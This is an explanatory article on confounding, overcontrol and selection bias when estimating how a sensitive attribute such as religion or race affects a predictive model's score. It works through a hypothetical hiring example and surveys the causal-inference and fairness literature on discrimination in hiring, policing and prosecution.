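# Confounding bias and overcontrol bias in estimating the effect of a sensitive attribute on a model's predictions

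## The quantity being estimated and the terms it needs

Confounding bias and overcontrol bias are errors in estimating a cause's effect from non-experimental data. Confounding bias arises when the analyst fails to adjust for a common cause of the two things under study, and overcontrol bias arises when the analyst adjusts for a variable through which the cause produces its effect. To adjust for a variable is to compare people who have the same value of it, usually by adding it to a regression. Both errors occur in audits that estimate how much a sensitive attribute (a characteristic such as religion, race, sex or age) changes a predictive model's score, the number the model returns for each person. The score is distinct from the outcome, the real-world result that developers trained the model to predict. For example, a hiring model's score is a forecast of the applicant's later job performance,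 which is the outcome.

Suppose an auditor needs to estimate how much religious observance changes the score that a hiring model gives to applicants for shop work. The auditor knows each applicant's observance, score and availability for weekend shifts. Regressing the score on observance alone gives a coefficient of −0.9, meaning that applicants one unit more observant score 0.9 points lower on average. Adding weekend availability to the regression changes the coefficient on observance to −0.5. In this hypothetical population, however, the total effect of observance on the score is −0.6, and the part that does not run through availability is −0.2. Both regressions are computed correctly, but neither coefficient equals either effect.

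The same problem arises with real data. *Regression adjustment for causal inference* (Ho, 2025) compares levels of glycated haemoglobin, a blood marker for diabetes, between people who met the World Health Organization's recommendation on physical activity and people who did not, using 3,013 respondents to the 2016 Health Survey for England. Active people had levels 2.7 mmol/mol lower in the raw comparison, 1.8 lower after adjustment for age, sex and education, and 1.7 lower when the regression also allowed for curved relationships. Adding obesity to that last regression reduced the gap to 1.5, and adding long-term illness instead reduced it to 1.4. The regression with obesity understates the effect of activity if inactivity makes people obese, but it is the right one if obesity makes people inactive. The survey took all its measurements at one time, so its data cannot show which came first.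 Ho is not very worried about this case because every estimate points in the same direction, but the choice of regression matters more to an auditor who must report the size of an effect as well as its sign.

### Causal graphs

Analysts use a causal graph to set out their assumptions about what affects what. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first directly changes the second. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, and often a stronger one than drawing it, because it rules out any direct effect. Analysts use their knowledge of the subject to decide which arrows to draw. In *When less conditioning provides better estimates*, a paper on how advantage passes from parents to children, Grätz (2022) calls drawing the graph a theoretical task, not an empirical one.

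Whether to adjust for a variable depends on its position in the causal graph. A confounder, or common cause, affects both the attribute and the score. For example, a rural upbringing may make people more religiously observant and may also lower their scores through the schools they attended. A mediator is a variable that the attribute affects and that in turn affects the score. For example, observant applicants might keep a day of rest, offer fewer weekend shifts, and score lower as a result.

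A collider is a variable that two others affect. If a shop shortlists anyone who can work weekends or has strong references, being shortlisted is a collider. The two traits may be unrelated among all applicants, but everyone on the shortlist who cannot work weekends has strong references, so the traits are associated there. Selection alone creates this association, even without a regression. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* explains that when the supposed cause and its effect both influence who gets into a study, analysing only the people who got in amounts to adjusting for a collider. An auditor who receives records only for shortlisted applicants is therefore already adjusting for one.

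### Interventions and the effects they define

The graph defines an effect through an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Detommaso, Brückner and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Bias Quantification for Continuous Treatments*, illustrate the difference between intervening and observing with raincoats. Seeing people in raincoats is good evidence that the street is wet, but putting a raincoat on somebody doesn't make the street wet. Pearl (2017), in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, describes intervening on a variable as erasing all the arrows that enter it and keeping the rest. Setting an applicant's observance from outside therefore cuts its link with upbringing, but upbringing still affects the score. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026)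 applies the same definition to a classifier's prediction by setting the protected attribute of a transaction to a reference value and checking whether the prediction would change.

The total effect is the change in the score when the attribute changes and everything it affects is allowed to change as a result. If an applicant becomes more religiously observant and therefore gives up Saturday shifts, and both changes affect the model's score, the total effect is their combined effect on the score.

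The direct effect is the change in the score when the attribute changes and the mediators stay the same. An example is the difference in score between two applications that match in weekend availability and everything else, except that one comes from a more observant person. Pearl (2013) connects this quantity with discrimination law in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which first appeared in 2001. He quotes a United States appeals court, which said in 1996 that the central question in an employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age, sex or religion "and everything else had been the same". Pearl argues that neither the effect of sex or race on qualifications nor the effect of qualifications on hiring is at issue in such a dispute.

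The indirect effect is the part of the effect that passes through the mediators. To isolate it, we hold the applicant's observance fixed and change weekend availability to what it would be if the applicant were more observant. Pearl gives an example of when this is useful. Suppose the law forbids employers to ask about an applicant's sex, and nothing else on the application reveals it. Any hiring preference that remains then comes from the indirect effect, and a legislator might well want to know its size before passing such a law.

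Outside linear models, the direct effect can depend on the level at which the mediator is fixed. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. The drug has a direct effect if aspirin is fixed at some positive dose, but not if it is fixed at zero, the patient's usual level without the drug. In a linear model the fixed level makes no difference, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, which is a good reason to begin with a linear example.

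### The running example

Let A be religious observance, U rural upbringing and M availability for weekend shifts, each on a numerical scale and measured from its average. Three equations connect them with the score:

A = kU + noise

M = aA + noise

score = bA + cM + gU

U and the two noise terms are independent of one another, and each has variance 1. An equation of this kind describes how a value is produced, so its equals sign applies in only one direction, and observance changes availability but not the reverse.

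| Coefficient | Arrow | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | U → A | 1 | a rural upbringing raises observance |
| a | A → M | −0.8 | observance reduces weekend availability |
| b | A → score | −0.2 | the model marks observance down |
| c | M → score | 0.5 | the model rewards weekend availability |
| g | U → score | −0.6 | the model marks a rural upbringing down |

The score has no noise of its own because it is a fixed function of the model's inputs, which are observance, availability and a school record that is a perfect proxy for U. The auditor does not have the school record. The numbers are hypothetical. Observance is an easier starting example because people do take it up and give it up, whereas philosophers and statisticians dispute whether a characteristic such as race can be a cause.

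Now raise observance by one unit from outside. The score falls by 0.2 at once, through b. Availability falls by 0.8, and since each unit of availability is worth half a point, the score loses another 0.4. Upbringing does not move, because an intervention on A has no influence on what came before it. The total effect is thus −0.6. Substituting the equation for M into the equation for the score gives the same result in symbols:

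score = bA + c(aA + noise) + gU = (b + ca)A + gU + c × noise

The direct effect is b = −0.2 and the indirect effect is ca = 0.5 × −0.8 = −0.4, so the total effect is b + ca = −0.6. Pearl's general rule for linear models is to multiply the coefficients along each directed path from the cause to the effect and add the products. The example has two such paths, A → score and A → M → score. The route from A back to U and on to the score is not a directed path because its first step goes against an arrow.

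### What a regression coefficient measures

A regression coefficient summarises differences between people. With a single explanatory variable, A, it is the slope of the best-fitting straight line, which equals the covariance of A and the score divided by the variance of A. When the regression contains another variable, the coefficient on A is the slope among people who share a value of that variable. In both cases the auditor compares more observant applicants with less observant ones, without changing anyone's observance, and the two groups may also differ in upbringing.

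In the running example, the variance of A is 2, and half of it comes from U. Applicants who are one unit more observant are therefore half a unit higher, on average, on rural upbringing. This difference in upbringing lowers their scores by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points, which is not an effect of observance. Adding this −0.3 to the total effect of −0.6 gives the −0.9 of the auditor's simple regression. Including availability in the regression removes the −0.4 that runs through M but not the −0.3 from upbringing, which leaves −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5. An auditor who obtained the school record could recover −0.6 by adjusting for upbringing alone, or −0.2 by adjusting for both upbringing and availability.

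Some sociologists argued that salary discrimination cases should compare the qualifications of equally paid men and women, not the salaries of equally qualified ones. Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, analyses this argument using a graph in which sex affects both qualifications and pay, and qualifications affect pay. He shows that men can earn more than equally qualified women and also be more qualified than equally paid women, without contradiction. In that graph, the coefficient on sex in a regression of pay on sex and qualifications equals the direct effect of sex on pay. The reverse comparison adjusts for pay, which is a common effect of sex and qualifications, so its sign does not reliably show whether the employer favours men.

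Bias here means the expected value of an estimate minus the effect the analyst wants to estimate. It does not mean unfairness, and an auditor could estimate without bias an effect that a court would find unlawful. Bias also differs from sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate. With ten million applicants, the simple regression would still give an estimate very close to −0.9. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) uses the same idea when it describes a "bad control" as a variable whose inclusion makes a coefficient differ from the effect it is meant to represent.

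Bias is defined relative to the effect being estimated, so the same estimate can have different biases, and an auditor cannot say how biased it is without specifying the effect. The adjusted coefficient of −0.5 differs from the total effect by +0.1 and from the direct effect by −0.3. Adjusting for a mediator is the wrong way to estimate a total effect, but −0.5 is still closer to the total effect than −0.9 is, because two errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

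Detommaso and colleagues write the association in the data as the sum of an effect and a bias. For a simple comparison of two groups, the bias is the difference in averages that would remain if both groups had the same value of the attribute. In the hiring example, the bias is −0.3, the disadvantage that the more observant applicants would still have, because of their upbringing, if everyone were equally observant. Work on algorithmic fairness makes the same split under other names. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) uses "total variation" for the raw difference between groups and "spurious effect" for what remains after the total effect is subtracted.

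Textbook treatments often assume a linear-Gaussian model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent normal noise. Deriving the slopes here requires the weighted sums but not the normal distribution. Multiplying the score equation by A and taking averages gives the covariance of A with the score, and this calculation uses only variances and covariances.

The results therefore also hold for a yes-or-no attribute. Let A be 1 for observant applicants and 0 for everyone else, and keep the equations for M and the score. The regression slope is then the difference in average score between the two groups. If observant applicants average half a unit more on U, that difference is −0.2 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.9, as before. The equation for A has to change, because a straight line plus independent normal noise cannot produce only zeros and ones. Pearl makes the same allowance when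 he places a binary variable in a linear system. That part of the model affects the slopes through the average difference in upbringing between the groups, however that difference came about.

Linearity is a restrictive assumption. As Pearl points out, it implies that every person responds to a change by the same amount, which may rule out populations made up of very different subgroups. It also fails for decisions with a cut-off, where a half-point change in score can alter the outcome for an applicant just above the cut-off but not for one far below it.

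### Where the three kinds of bias come from

Pearl traces the advice against adjusting for a variable on the pathway between cause and effect to Cox in 1958, and the false association that comes from selecting on a common effect to Berkson in 1946. In *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (2004), Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins used causal graphs to show that many biases epidemiologists knew by separate names all come from conditioning on a common effect of two variables. One variable is the exposure or a cause of it, and the other is the outcome or a cause of it. They noted that some adjustments for variables affected by earlier exposure share this structure.

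Sociologists developed the division into three kinds of bias, which treats overcontrol as a separate kind. Detommaso and colleagues credit it to a 2013 handbook chapter by Felix Elwert, and Grätz takes his definitions from a 2014 article by Elwert and Christopher Winship. Confounding bias comes from leaving out a common cause. Overcontrol bias is the error in an estimated total effect caused by adjusting for a mediator or a consequence of one. Endogenous selection bias comes from adjusting for a collider or one of its consequences, or from selecting people on it. Grätz adds that confounding comes from failing to adjust for something, while the other two come from adjusting for something the analyst should have left alone.

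Adjusting for one variable can cause more than one of these errors. Grätz's example is a regression of children's attainment on their parents' education and occupation. Education affects occupation, so adjusting for occupation removes part of education's total effect. But parents' interest in their children's schooling may affect both occupation and attainment. Occupation is then a collider as well as a mediator, and adjusting for it creates an association between parental education and that unmeasured interest. In the hiring example, only observance and independent noise affect weekend availability (M), so adjusting for M causes overcontrol bias in the estimated total effect but no endogenous selection bias. If a long illness lowered both an applicant's availability and the grades on the school record, adjusting for M would cause endogenous selection bias too.

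## Deciding what a change in the attribute means and which effect is wanted

An auditor estimating "the effect of race" or "the effect of sex" on a score has to say what would change, because these phrases can refer to several quantities. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, describes two analysts who use the same hiring data to estimate how much applicants' evaluations would change, on average, if their gender were different. In this example, gender affects work experience by α and directly affects the evaluation by β, and each unit of experience adds one point to the evaluation. One analyst changes gender in the equations, lets experience change as a result, and reports the total effect, α + β. The other compares men and women with the same experience and reports the direct effect, β. De Lara proves that the two methods generally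 agree only if gender has no effect on experience.

### What would change, and when

A change in the attribute could mean that the trait itself was different from birth, with the same applicant born to parents of another race, or into a religious family instead of a secular one. This change precedes everything an employer could measure, so schooling, neighbourhood, work history and weekend availability may all differ. The effect includes a lifetime of such differences and is very hard to estimate. Benmarhnia, Hajat and Kaufman (2021), in *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, note that the common causes of race and health are mostly diffuse historical and political processes, which no dataset covers.

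Alternatively, the auditor might change only what a decision-maker perceives. A recruiter forms a belief about an applicant's race or religion at a particular moment, perhaps on reading a name or a line about volunteering at a mosque. Changing that belief can affect the decision by changing what the recruiter infers from the application, such as whether the applicant would work on a Friday or a Saturday. The applicant's schooling and past jobs stay the same because they came before the recruiter formed the belief.

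Changing one field in a file comes later still, after the application is complete. The auditor edits the entry for observance, leaves the other entries alone and reruns the model. Only the score can change, unless the software computes some of the other inputs from the edited one.

In the hiring example, editing the field lowers the score by 0.2 for each unit of observance. The total effect of −0.6 is for a different change, in which an adult becomes more observant. That change can affect weekend availability but not the adult's rural upbringing, which is in the past. If the auditor instead meant being born into an observant family, upbringing could be one of the consequences, and the arrow from upbringing to observance would no longer describe the change. When the change happens therefore determines which graph the auditor should draw, including whether family income is a cause or a result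 of the attribute.

### Whether a trait that nobody can change has an effect

Many statisticians reject the idea of changing the attribute from birth. Paul Holland's maxim "no causation without manipulation" (1986) limits causes to things that an experimenter could in principle assign. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) connects the maxim with Cook and Campbell's 1979 textbook on experimental design, and explains that the maxim rules out race and gender as causes because nobody can assign them to a person.

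The objection concerns meaning as well as practicality. A causal effect compares what happens to a person under one value of the cause with what would have happened to them under another. If nobody can say how the person would have come to have the other value, that half of the comparison has no definite meaning. The applicant's imagined parents might be rich or poor, recent immigrants or not, and each version could lead to a different score. Benmarhnia and colleagues relate this to the consistency assumption, which requires everyone with a given value of the cause to have received the same version of it. Greiner (2007), in *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics*, reports the further difficulty that if race and sex date from birth, virtually every variable an analyst could adjust for comes afterwards.

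Pearl and others reply that an effect can exist without a feasible experiment, because an intervention in a causal model is enough to define it. For example, the moon's gravity causes the tides, although nobody can move the moon. This answers the demand for an experiment, but it is less help with the vagueness about what a change in race means. We can use physics to work out what else would change if the moon moved, but an analyst of race has to specify what else would change with race.

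Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, replace the trait with somebody's perception of it. An experimenter can change a perception, for example by putting a different name on a résumé. A perception also happens at a particular time, which separates the variables that come before the treatment from those that come after. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, remarks that entire lawsuits sometimes depend on that separation. The approach requires naming a particular decision-maker, which is not always possible. Greiner gives the examples of the effect of gender on salaries nationwide and the effect of a candidate's race on an election.

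VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) kept race in the regression but changed the interpretation of its coefficient. Benmarhnia and colleagues summarise two versions of their proposal. In the stronger version, the effect of race is the joint effect of its components, some of which an intervention could conceivably change. In the weaker version, the coefficient is the part of an observed inequality that would remain if some other condition, such as socioeconomic status, had a different distribution. This interpretation requires no claim about changing race. For example, in a regression of health on race, air pollution and age, the coefficient on race estimates the gap that would remain if Black people breathed the same air as white people of the same age.

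Under the weaker interpretation, the two regression coefficients in the hiring example that matched neither the total nor the direct effect become useful. If an employer's new shift system gave everyone the same distribution of weekend availability, whatever their observance, the raw gap of 0.9 points would shrink to the adjusted 0.5. The auditor does not need the school record for this calculation, because the remaining gap is meant to include the effect of upbringing, but must have measured any common cause of availability and the score. Benmarhnia and colleagues add that ordinary regression fails if race affects another mediator that in turn affects the one being adjusted for. The hiring example has neither problem.

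### Whether the attribute is separable from its consequences

Replacing race with perceived race assumes that an analyst can change the perception while keeping the rest of the case the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reject this assumption. They start from the view that race is socially constructed, meaning that ancestry or skin colour may place a person in a category, but unequal social relations give the category its meaning. A prosecutor's perception of an arrestee as Black therefore includes beliefs about where the arrestee probably lives and how likely the police were to have arrested him before, and the prosecutor reads the rest of the file in the light of those beliefs.

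Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give two examples of how making two files alike in one respect makes them different in another. In the first, a prosecutor is told that a Black and a white arrestee were both picked up in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The white arrestee's presence there is unexpected, while the Black arrestee's is not. In the second, both files list no prior arrests. A clean record is more surprising for someone from a heavily policed group, so the same entry can carry different information. They conclude that no purely statistical rule can sort variables into confounders and parts of the treatment. An analyst who holds prior arrests fixed has assumed that prosecutors ought to treat people with equal records equally. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had gone further, arguing that a counterfactual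 causal relation cannot identify an action as discriminatory without a moral theory of what is fair.

The criticism combines a claim about psychology, which experiments can test, with a claim about what an effect of race can be. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) had treated assessing discrimination as a problem of causal inference. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, tries to keep that approach while accepting much of the constructivist account. Leavitt begins with an earlier experiment on religion and hiring in France. Researchers sent employers résumés from applicants of Senegalese origin, varying only the applicants' religion, and employers were less likely to respond to the apparently Muslim applicant. This isolated the effect of religion, but the French debate is mostly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin,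 and the experiment included neither group.

Leavitt then reanalyses an experiment by Zárate and colleagues (2024) in which Hispanic adults in the United States listened to a campaign speech and rated the speaker from 0 to 1. The written introduction named him either Josh Martin, who is White, or Josué Martínez, who is Latino. The speech was either all in English or included two Spanish sentences, spoken in an American or a native accent. The average ratings among respondents who heard some Spanish were as follows.

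| Candidate | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 |

With the accent held equal, the candidate's ethnicity makes almost no difference (estimate −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03). But real candidates' accents differ by ethnicity. Among candidates for the House of Representatives who advertised in Spanish between 2010 and 2018, 96% of the Anglos had an American accent and 83% of the Hispanics had a native accent. Weighting each row of the table by these shares gives about 0.60 for the Hispanic candidate and 0.50 for the Anglo, an effect of 0.10 (interval 0.04 to 0.15).

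Both estimates come from the same randomised experiment. Leavitt shows that an unbiased estimate requires every decision-maker to have the same chance of receiving each version of the file, and every version used in the comparison to have some chance of appearing. Race does not have to be independent of the other entries in the file, so a comparison that lets associated traits vary with race is as well defined as one that holds them fixed. This weakens the argument that causal inference can only study race separated from its social content.

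The experiment also supports the psychological part of the criticism. When the Anglo candidate spoke English, 8% of respondents took him to be Hispanic, but 35% did so when he spoke Spanish with a native accent. Perceived ethnicity therefore depended on speech as well as on the name and label. When the speech was in English, respondents whose perception followed the name and label rated the candidate 0.14 higher if they perceived him as Hispanic, but Leavitt found no clear effect in the two Spanish conditions. So the direct effect depends on the level at which the analyst fixes the other variable, here speech, as in Pearl's aspirin example.

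The criticism is still right that an analyst has to choose which effect to estimate and cannot use data to settle the choice. The whole 0.10 comes from the accents, since the two candidates' ratings hardly differ within either accent. Someone who thinks of accent as separate from ethnicity will call it an effect of accent. Leavitt accepts this and says that the choice depends on what one takes the category to be, or on which differences one thinks may justify unequal treatment. An analyst can also take a middle course, holding fixed the traits that could justify a decision and letting the others vary. Leavitt's example is a study of police use of force that compares civilians who are equally likely to be carrying a weapon, but lets dress and neighbourhood differ by race.

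*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) instead replies that a person's race at one time can affect the social positions they occupy later, and that those positions need not be part of what race is. It also reports Weinberger's argument that race can be socially constructed without consisting of its signals, such as names. These arguments make it possible to draw a causal arrow from race to a name or a job, but they do not settle what a recruiter has in mind when reading the name.

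The separation is easier for a trained model in one respect, because the model's inputs are distinct fields and it returns a score for any combination of them, including combinations that rarely occur. The direct effect of −0.2 in the hiring example therefore exists whatever view one takes of social categories. The constructivist criticism applies to what an auditor may conclude from that effect. If the model has learned to score a clean record differently for different groups, the auditor still has to decide whether equal records deserve equal scores.

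If the auditor weights each file by how common it is among applicants at that level of observance, Leavitt's comparison of typical group members equals the raw gap of −0.9, because the model always gives identical files identical scores. This is a causal effect in the sense that replacing one group's typical files with the other's would change the model's average score by that amount, but it is not the effect of becoming more observant on an applicant's score.

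### Police records and the timing of the treatment

Choosing a perception as the treatment also requires choosing whose perception, which matters most when several people make decisions in turn. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) studied this problem in police use of force, where administrative records cover only the people whom officers decided to stop, and race may have influenced that decision. They argued that comparisons within such records are biased, and that correcting the bias requires implausible assumptions, such as that officers did not discriminate when deciding whom to stop.

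Stop records can mislead. Suppose officers see 100 white and 100 Black people, and 20 in each group behave suspiciously. The officers stop all 40, and also stop 20 Black people whose behaviour is unremarkable. They use force against 50% of the white people they stop for suspicious behaviour, and would use it against 10% of unremarkable white people if they stopped any. For Black people the rates are 60% and 20%. The stop records therefore show force against 10 of 20 white people (50%) and 16 of 40 Black people (40%). Officers appear gentler with Black people although they are harsher with them at each level of behaviour. The comparison fails because a stop is a collider, affected by both race and behaviour, and the records include 20 Black people who did nothing suspicious but no such white people. Of everyone they see, officers use force against 10% of white people and 16% of Black people,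 so the total effect of perceived race is an increase of six percentage points.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, argue that the timing depends on which decision the analyst is studying. Their example is a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to charge. The arrest happens after the police officer perceives the person's race but before the prosecutor does. Changing the description of race in the file could therefore change the charging decision but not the arrest. The officer's report is also already in the file when the prosecutor opens it, so an analyst studying the prosecutor's decision should adjust for the report, even if it is a product of discrimination.

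Their estimand, the quantity they want to estimate, is the second-stage sample average treatment effect. Write Y(Black) for the decision that a prosecutor would make on perceiving the arrested person as Black, with 1 for a charge and 0 for none, and Y(white) for the decision on perceiving the same person as white. Then:

effect = average of Y(Black) − Y(white) among people whom the police arrested

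Gaebler and colleagues contrast this with a total effect, in which both the officer and the prosecutor perceive a different race, so that some people would avoid arrest altogether. They also point out that whether an effect is called total or second-stage depends on the starting point the analyst chooses. The combined effect on arrest and charging is a total effect among people the police have stopped, but a second-stage effect if the analyst starts with everyone an officer has spotted and treats the stop as the first stage. No starting point is free of earlier influences, since race may have affected which neighbourhood the officer patrols.

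To estimate the second-stage effect from records, they need an assumption they call subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded case features, the race that the prosecutor perceives must be independent of the two potential decisions, Y(Black) and Y(white). This fails if, for example, prosecutors rely on witness statements the analyst has not seen and these are more common in one group's files. The method also needs overlap, which means every type of case must have some chance of involving either group. In the policing example above, overlap fails for unremarkable behaviour because the officers stopped no white people in that category. If both conditions hold, the analyst can compare charging rates within each type of case and average the differences, weighting each type by its share of arrests.

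Gaebler and colleagues tested the argument on simulated data in which both officers and prosecutors discriminate. They generated 10,000 datasets of 100,000 people for each of 25 combinations of officer and prosecutor bias. Estimates that adjusted for criminal history and the officer's report recovered the true effect on charging, however biased the arrests were. Estimates that left out the report were too low, and their nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 1% to 30% of the time.

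They then applied the method to felony arrests between 2013 and 2019 in a large American county. The analysis of race covered 25,918 cases, 14,686 involving Black people and 11,232 involving non-Hispanic white people. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people and 50% of the white people. After adjustment for criminal history, alleged offence, location, weapons and other features, the charging rate for Black people was 0.8 percentage points lower than for white people, with an interval from 1.8 lower to 0.2 higher. In a parallel analysis of gender, the rate for men was 2.5 points higher than for similar women.

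These results suggest little direct effect of perceived race on charging, but they depend on how complete the files are. The data lacked some of the forensic evidence, for example. An omitted variable as informative as criminal history would not reverse the sign of the race estimate, but one as informative as the alleged offence could. The estimate also excludes any effect of race before the file reached the prosecutor. Prosecutors charged Black and white people at nearly the same rate in drug-possession cases, yet 62% of the people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population. Gaebler and colleagues say this disparity may be unjustified even if no prosecutor acted from racial animus.

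Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use this study as their main example. They dispute separating the prosecutor's discrimination from the discrimination accumulated at earlier stages, because earlier arrests helped create the beliefs that prosecutors now hold about Black defendants. They are right that equal charging rates for equal records don't prove fair treatment, since a fair prosecutor might discount an arrest that resulted from heavy policing. This is an objection to calling the estimate a measure of discrimination, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong about how charging would change if the same file described the defendant's race differently.

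Gaebler and colleagues disagree with Knox and co-authors less than it first seems. They concede that use of force is a hard case, because the same officer often decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and it is difficult to imagine that officer's perception of race changing in between. Their argument works best when a different person makes the second decision, starting from a file.

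A hiring model is in that position if a recruiter shortlists applicants before the model receives the observance field and scores them. An auditor who has all of the model's inputs can estimate the model's direct effect among shortlisted applicants, even if the recruiter discriminated. If the school record is missing, the auditor can't estimate this effect because upbringing still confounds the comparison. Estimating the effect of the whole hiring process also requires records of the applicants the recruiter turned away.

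### Matching the question to the effect

The table gives the effect needed for each question, with its value per unit of observance in the hiring example.

| Auditor's question | What changes | Effect needed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model mark applicants down for observance itself? | the observance field only | direct effect | −0.2 |
| Does the model add to any discrimination at the shortlisting stage? | the observance field, after shortlisting | direct effect among shortlisted applicants | −0.2 |
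| How much would an adult's score change if they became more observant? | observance, with availability free to follow | total effect | −0.6 |
| How much of that change comes through weekend availability? | availability, as greater observance would change it | indirect effect | −0.4 |
| What gap would remain if availability no longer differed with observance? | the distribution of availability | remaining disparity | −0.5 |
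| How differently does the model score typical applicants from each group? | the whole file | contrast between typical members, equal to the raw gap | −0.9 |

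## Sorting variables into causes and consequences of the attribute

After choosing an effect to estimate, the auditor has to work out which variables come before the attribute and which come after it. This takes four steps:

1. List every variable that might affect the attribute or the score, whether or not anyone measured it. Include whatever determined who is in the data, such as shortlisting.
2. Date each variable relative to the change in the attribute that the auditor has in mind.
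3. Draw an arrow from each variable to every later one that it might directly affect, leaving an arrow out only for a good reason.
4. Mark the variables that are missing from the data.

When sorting variables by date, the auditor should use the date a variable took its value, not the date it was recorded. An application form collects religious observance and weekend availability at the same time, but the applicant may have become observant years earlier and given up Saturday shifts as a result. If the attribute can change during a person's life, similar events can happen before or after the change. For someone who converts at thirty, a job held at twenty-five may have influenced the conversion, and a job taken at thirty-five may be a result of it. A single field for employment history combines causes and consequences, so the auditor should split it by date if the records allow.

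The arrows into a model's score are easier to draw than the arrows into an outcome, because the score depends only on the model's inputs. Any other variable can affect the score only through an input. In the hiring example, upbringing affects the score through the school record that the model receives. By contrast, nobody has a complete list of what affects an applicant's later job performance.

### The adjustment criterion

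The auditor can then use the graph to choose which variables to adjust for. To estimate a total effect, the chosen set of variables must meet two conditions:

- It contains no mediator, and no consequence of a mediator or of the score.
- It closes every path between the attribute and the score, except the directed paths from the attribute to the score.

A path is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point. Adjusting for a variable in the middle of a path closes the path, unless the variable is a collider on it. A path that contains a collider is closed without any adjustment, and adjusting for the collider or one of its consequences can open it.

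In the hiring example, the adjustment set has to close the path through upbringing and leave the path through weekend availability open. The one set that does both contains only upbringing.

| Variables adjusted for | Path through upbringing (U) | Path through availability (M) | Coefficient on observance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | open | open | −0.9 |
| U | closed | open | −0.6, the total effect |
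| M | open | closed | −0.5 |
| U and M | closed | closed | −0.2, the direct effect |

For the direct effect in a linear model, the adjustment set must instead close every path between the attribute and the score except the single arrow from the attribute to the score, and it must contain no consequence of the score. Here, the set must include both U and M.

Some variables that come before the attribute are also unsafe to adjust for. Suppose religious parents tend to raise observant children, rich parents tend to raise children who score well, and both kinds of parent favour a fee-paying church school. Attendance is then a collider between the parents' religion and their income. Pupils at the school whose parents are not religious mostly have rich parents, since a family that was neither religious nor rich would be unlikely to choose it. Among applicants with the same schooling, the less observant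 therefore come from richer families on average, and this difference in income biases an estimate that adjusts for attendance. Adjusting for parental income as well would close the path that adjusting for attendance opened.

Pearl's back-door criterion is slightly stricter than the rule for total effects. It rules out adjusting for any consequence of the attribute, even one with no influence on the score. An auditor can still follow it without difficulty, because closing the other paths never requires adjusting for a consequence of the attribute.

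### Attributes that share a cause with the score

Religion and political belief share causes with most scores. Parents, region and schooling influence people's beliefs as well as their qualifications and work history. A move to a city or a period of unemployment can also change an adult's beliefs. An auditor of either attribute should therefore expect confounding bias in the raw gap.

Sex at conception is close to random. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, compare sex at birth across a country to a large randomised trial, but note that the comparison is approximate. Sex-selective abortion is one exception, because it makes a child's sex at birth depend on the family. Where the approximation holds, boys and girls are born into similar families, so the raw difference between men's and women's scores in the whole population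 is close to the total effect of sex. Education and occupation come later, so adjusting for them would cause overcontrol bias.

Fawkes and colleagues do not extend this argument to race, because a child's race is correlated at birth with the family's education, social status and neighbourhood. If race means ancestry or appearance alone, the auditor should adjust for these background differences because they affect later life. If race means a position in society that includes inherited disadvantage, adjusting for them removes part of what the auditor wants to measure. Adding the parents' race to the graph does not solve this problem, since the same correlations existed when the parents were born.

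A variable that is clearly a cause of the attribute may still have an objectionable influence on the score. Kusner and co-authors raised this problem when they proposed counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if their sensitive attribute had been different. If only the applicant's own race is protected, a model could still penalise people for their mother's race. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) argues, in reply to Fawkes and colleagues, that deciding which attributes to protect is a value judgement that no automatic procedure should make. Adjusting for parents' race removes its influence from the estimate but does not show that the influence is acceptable.

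### Selection into the data

Even an attribute with no causes can be associated with other traits in a particular dataset. Law-school admissions records cover only people who went to college, took the entrance test and applied. Fawkes and colleagues consider what would have happened to the men in such records had they been born female. In the 1950s, most would probably not have gone to college, so they would have had no college grades to compare. The women who did apply are therefore a poor guide to what those men's grades would have been.

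To state the problem formally, let T(a) be the grades and other traits a person would have if their attribute had the value a. In a randomised trial, T(a) is independent of the attribute A, a property called ignorability. Many methods in the fairness literature use a causal model in which nothing causes the attribute and the noise terms are independent. Fawkes and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can give the right counterfactuals for a dataset only if ignorability holds among the people in it:

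T(a) is independent of A, given S = 1

Here S is 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. The condition holds if the dataset is the whole population or a random sample of it. Otherwise the influences on selection would have to cancel exactly, an assumption that is hard to defend in practice.

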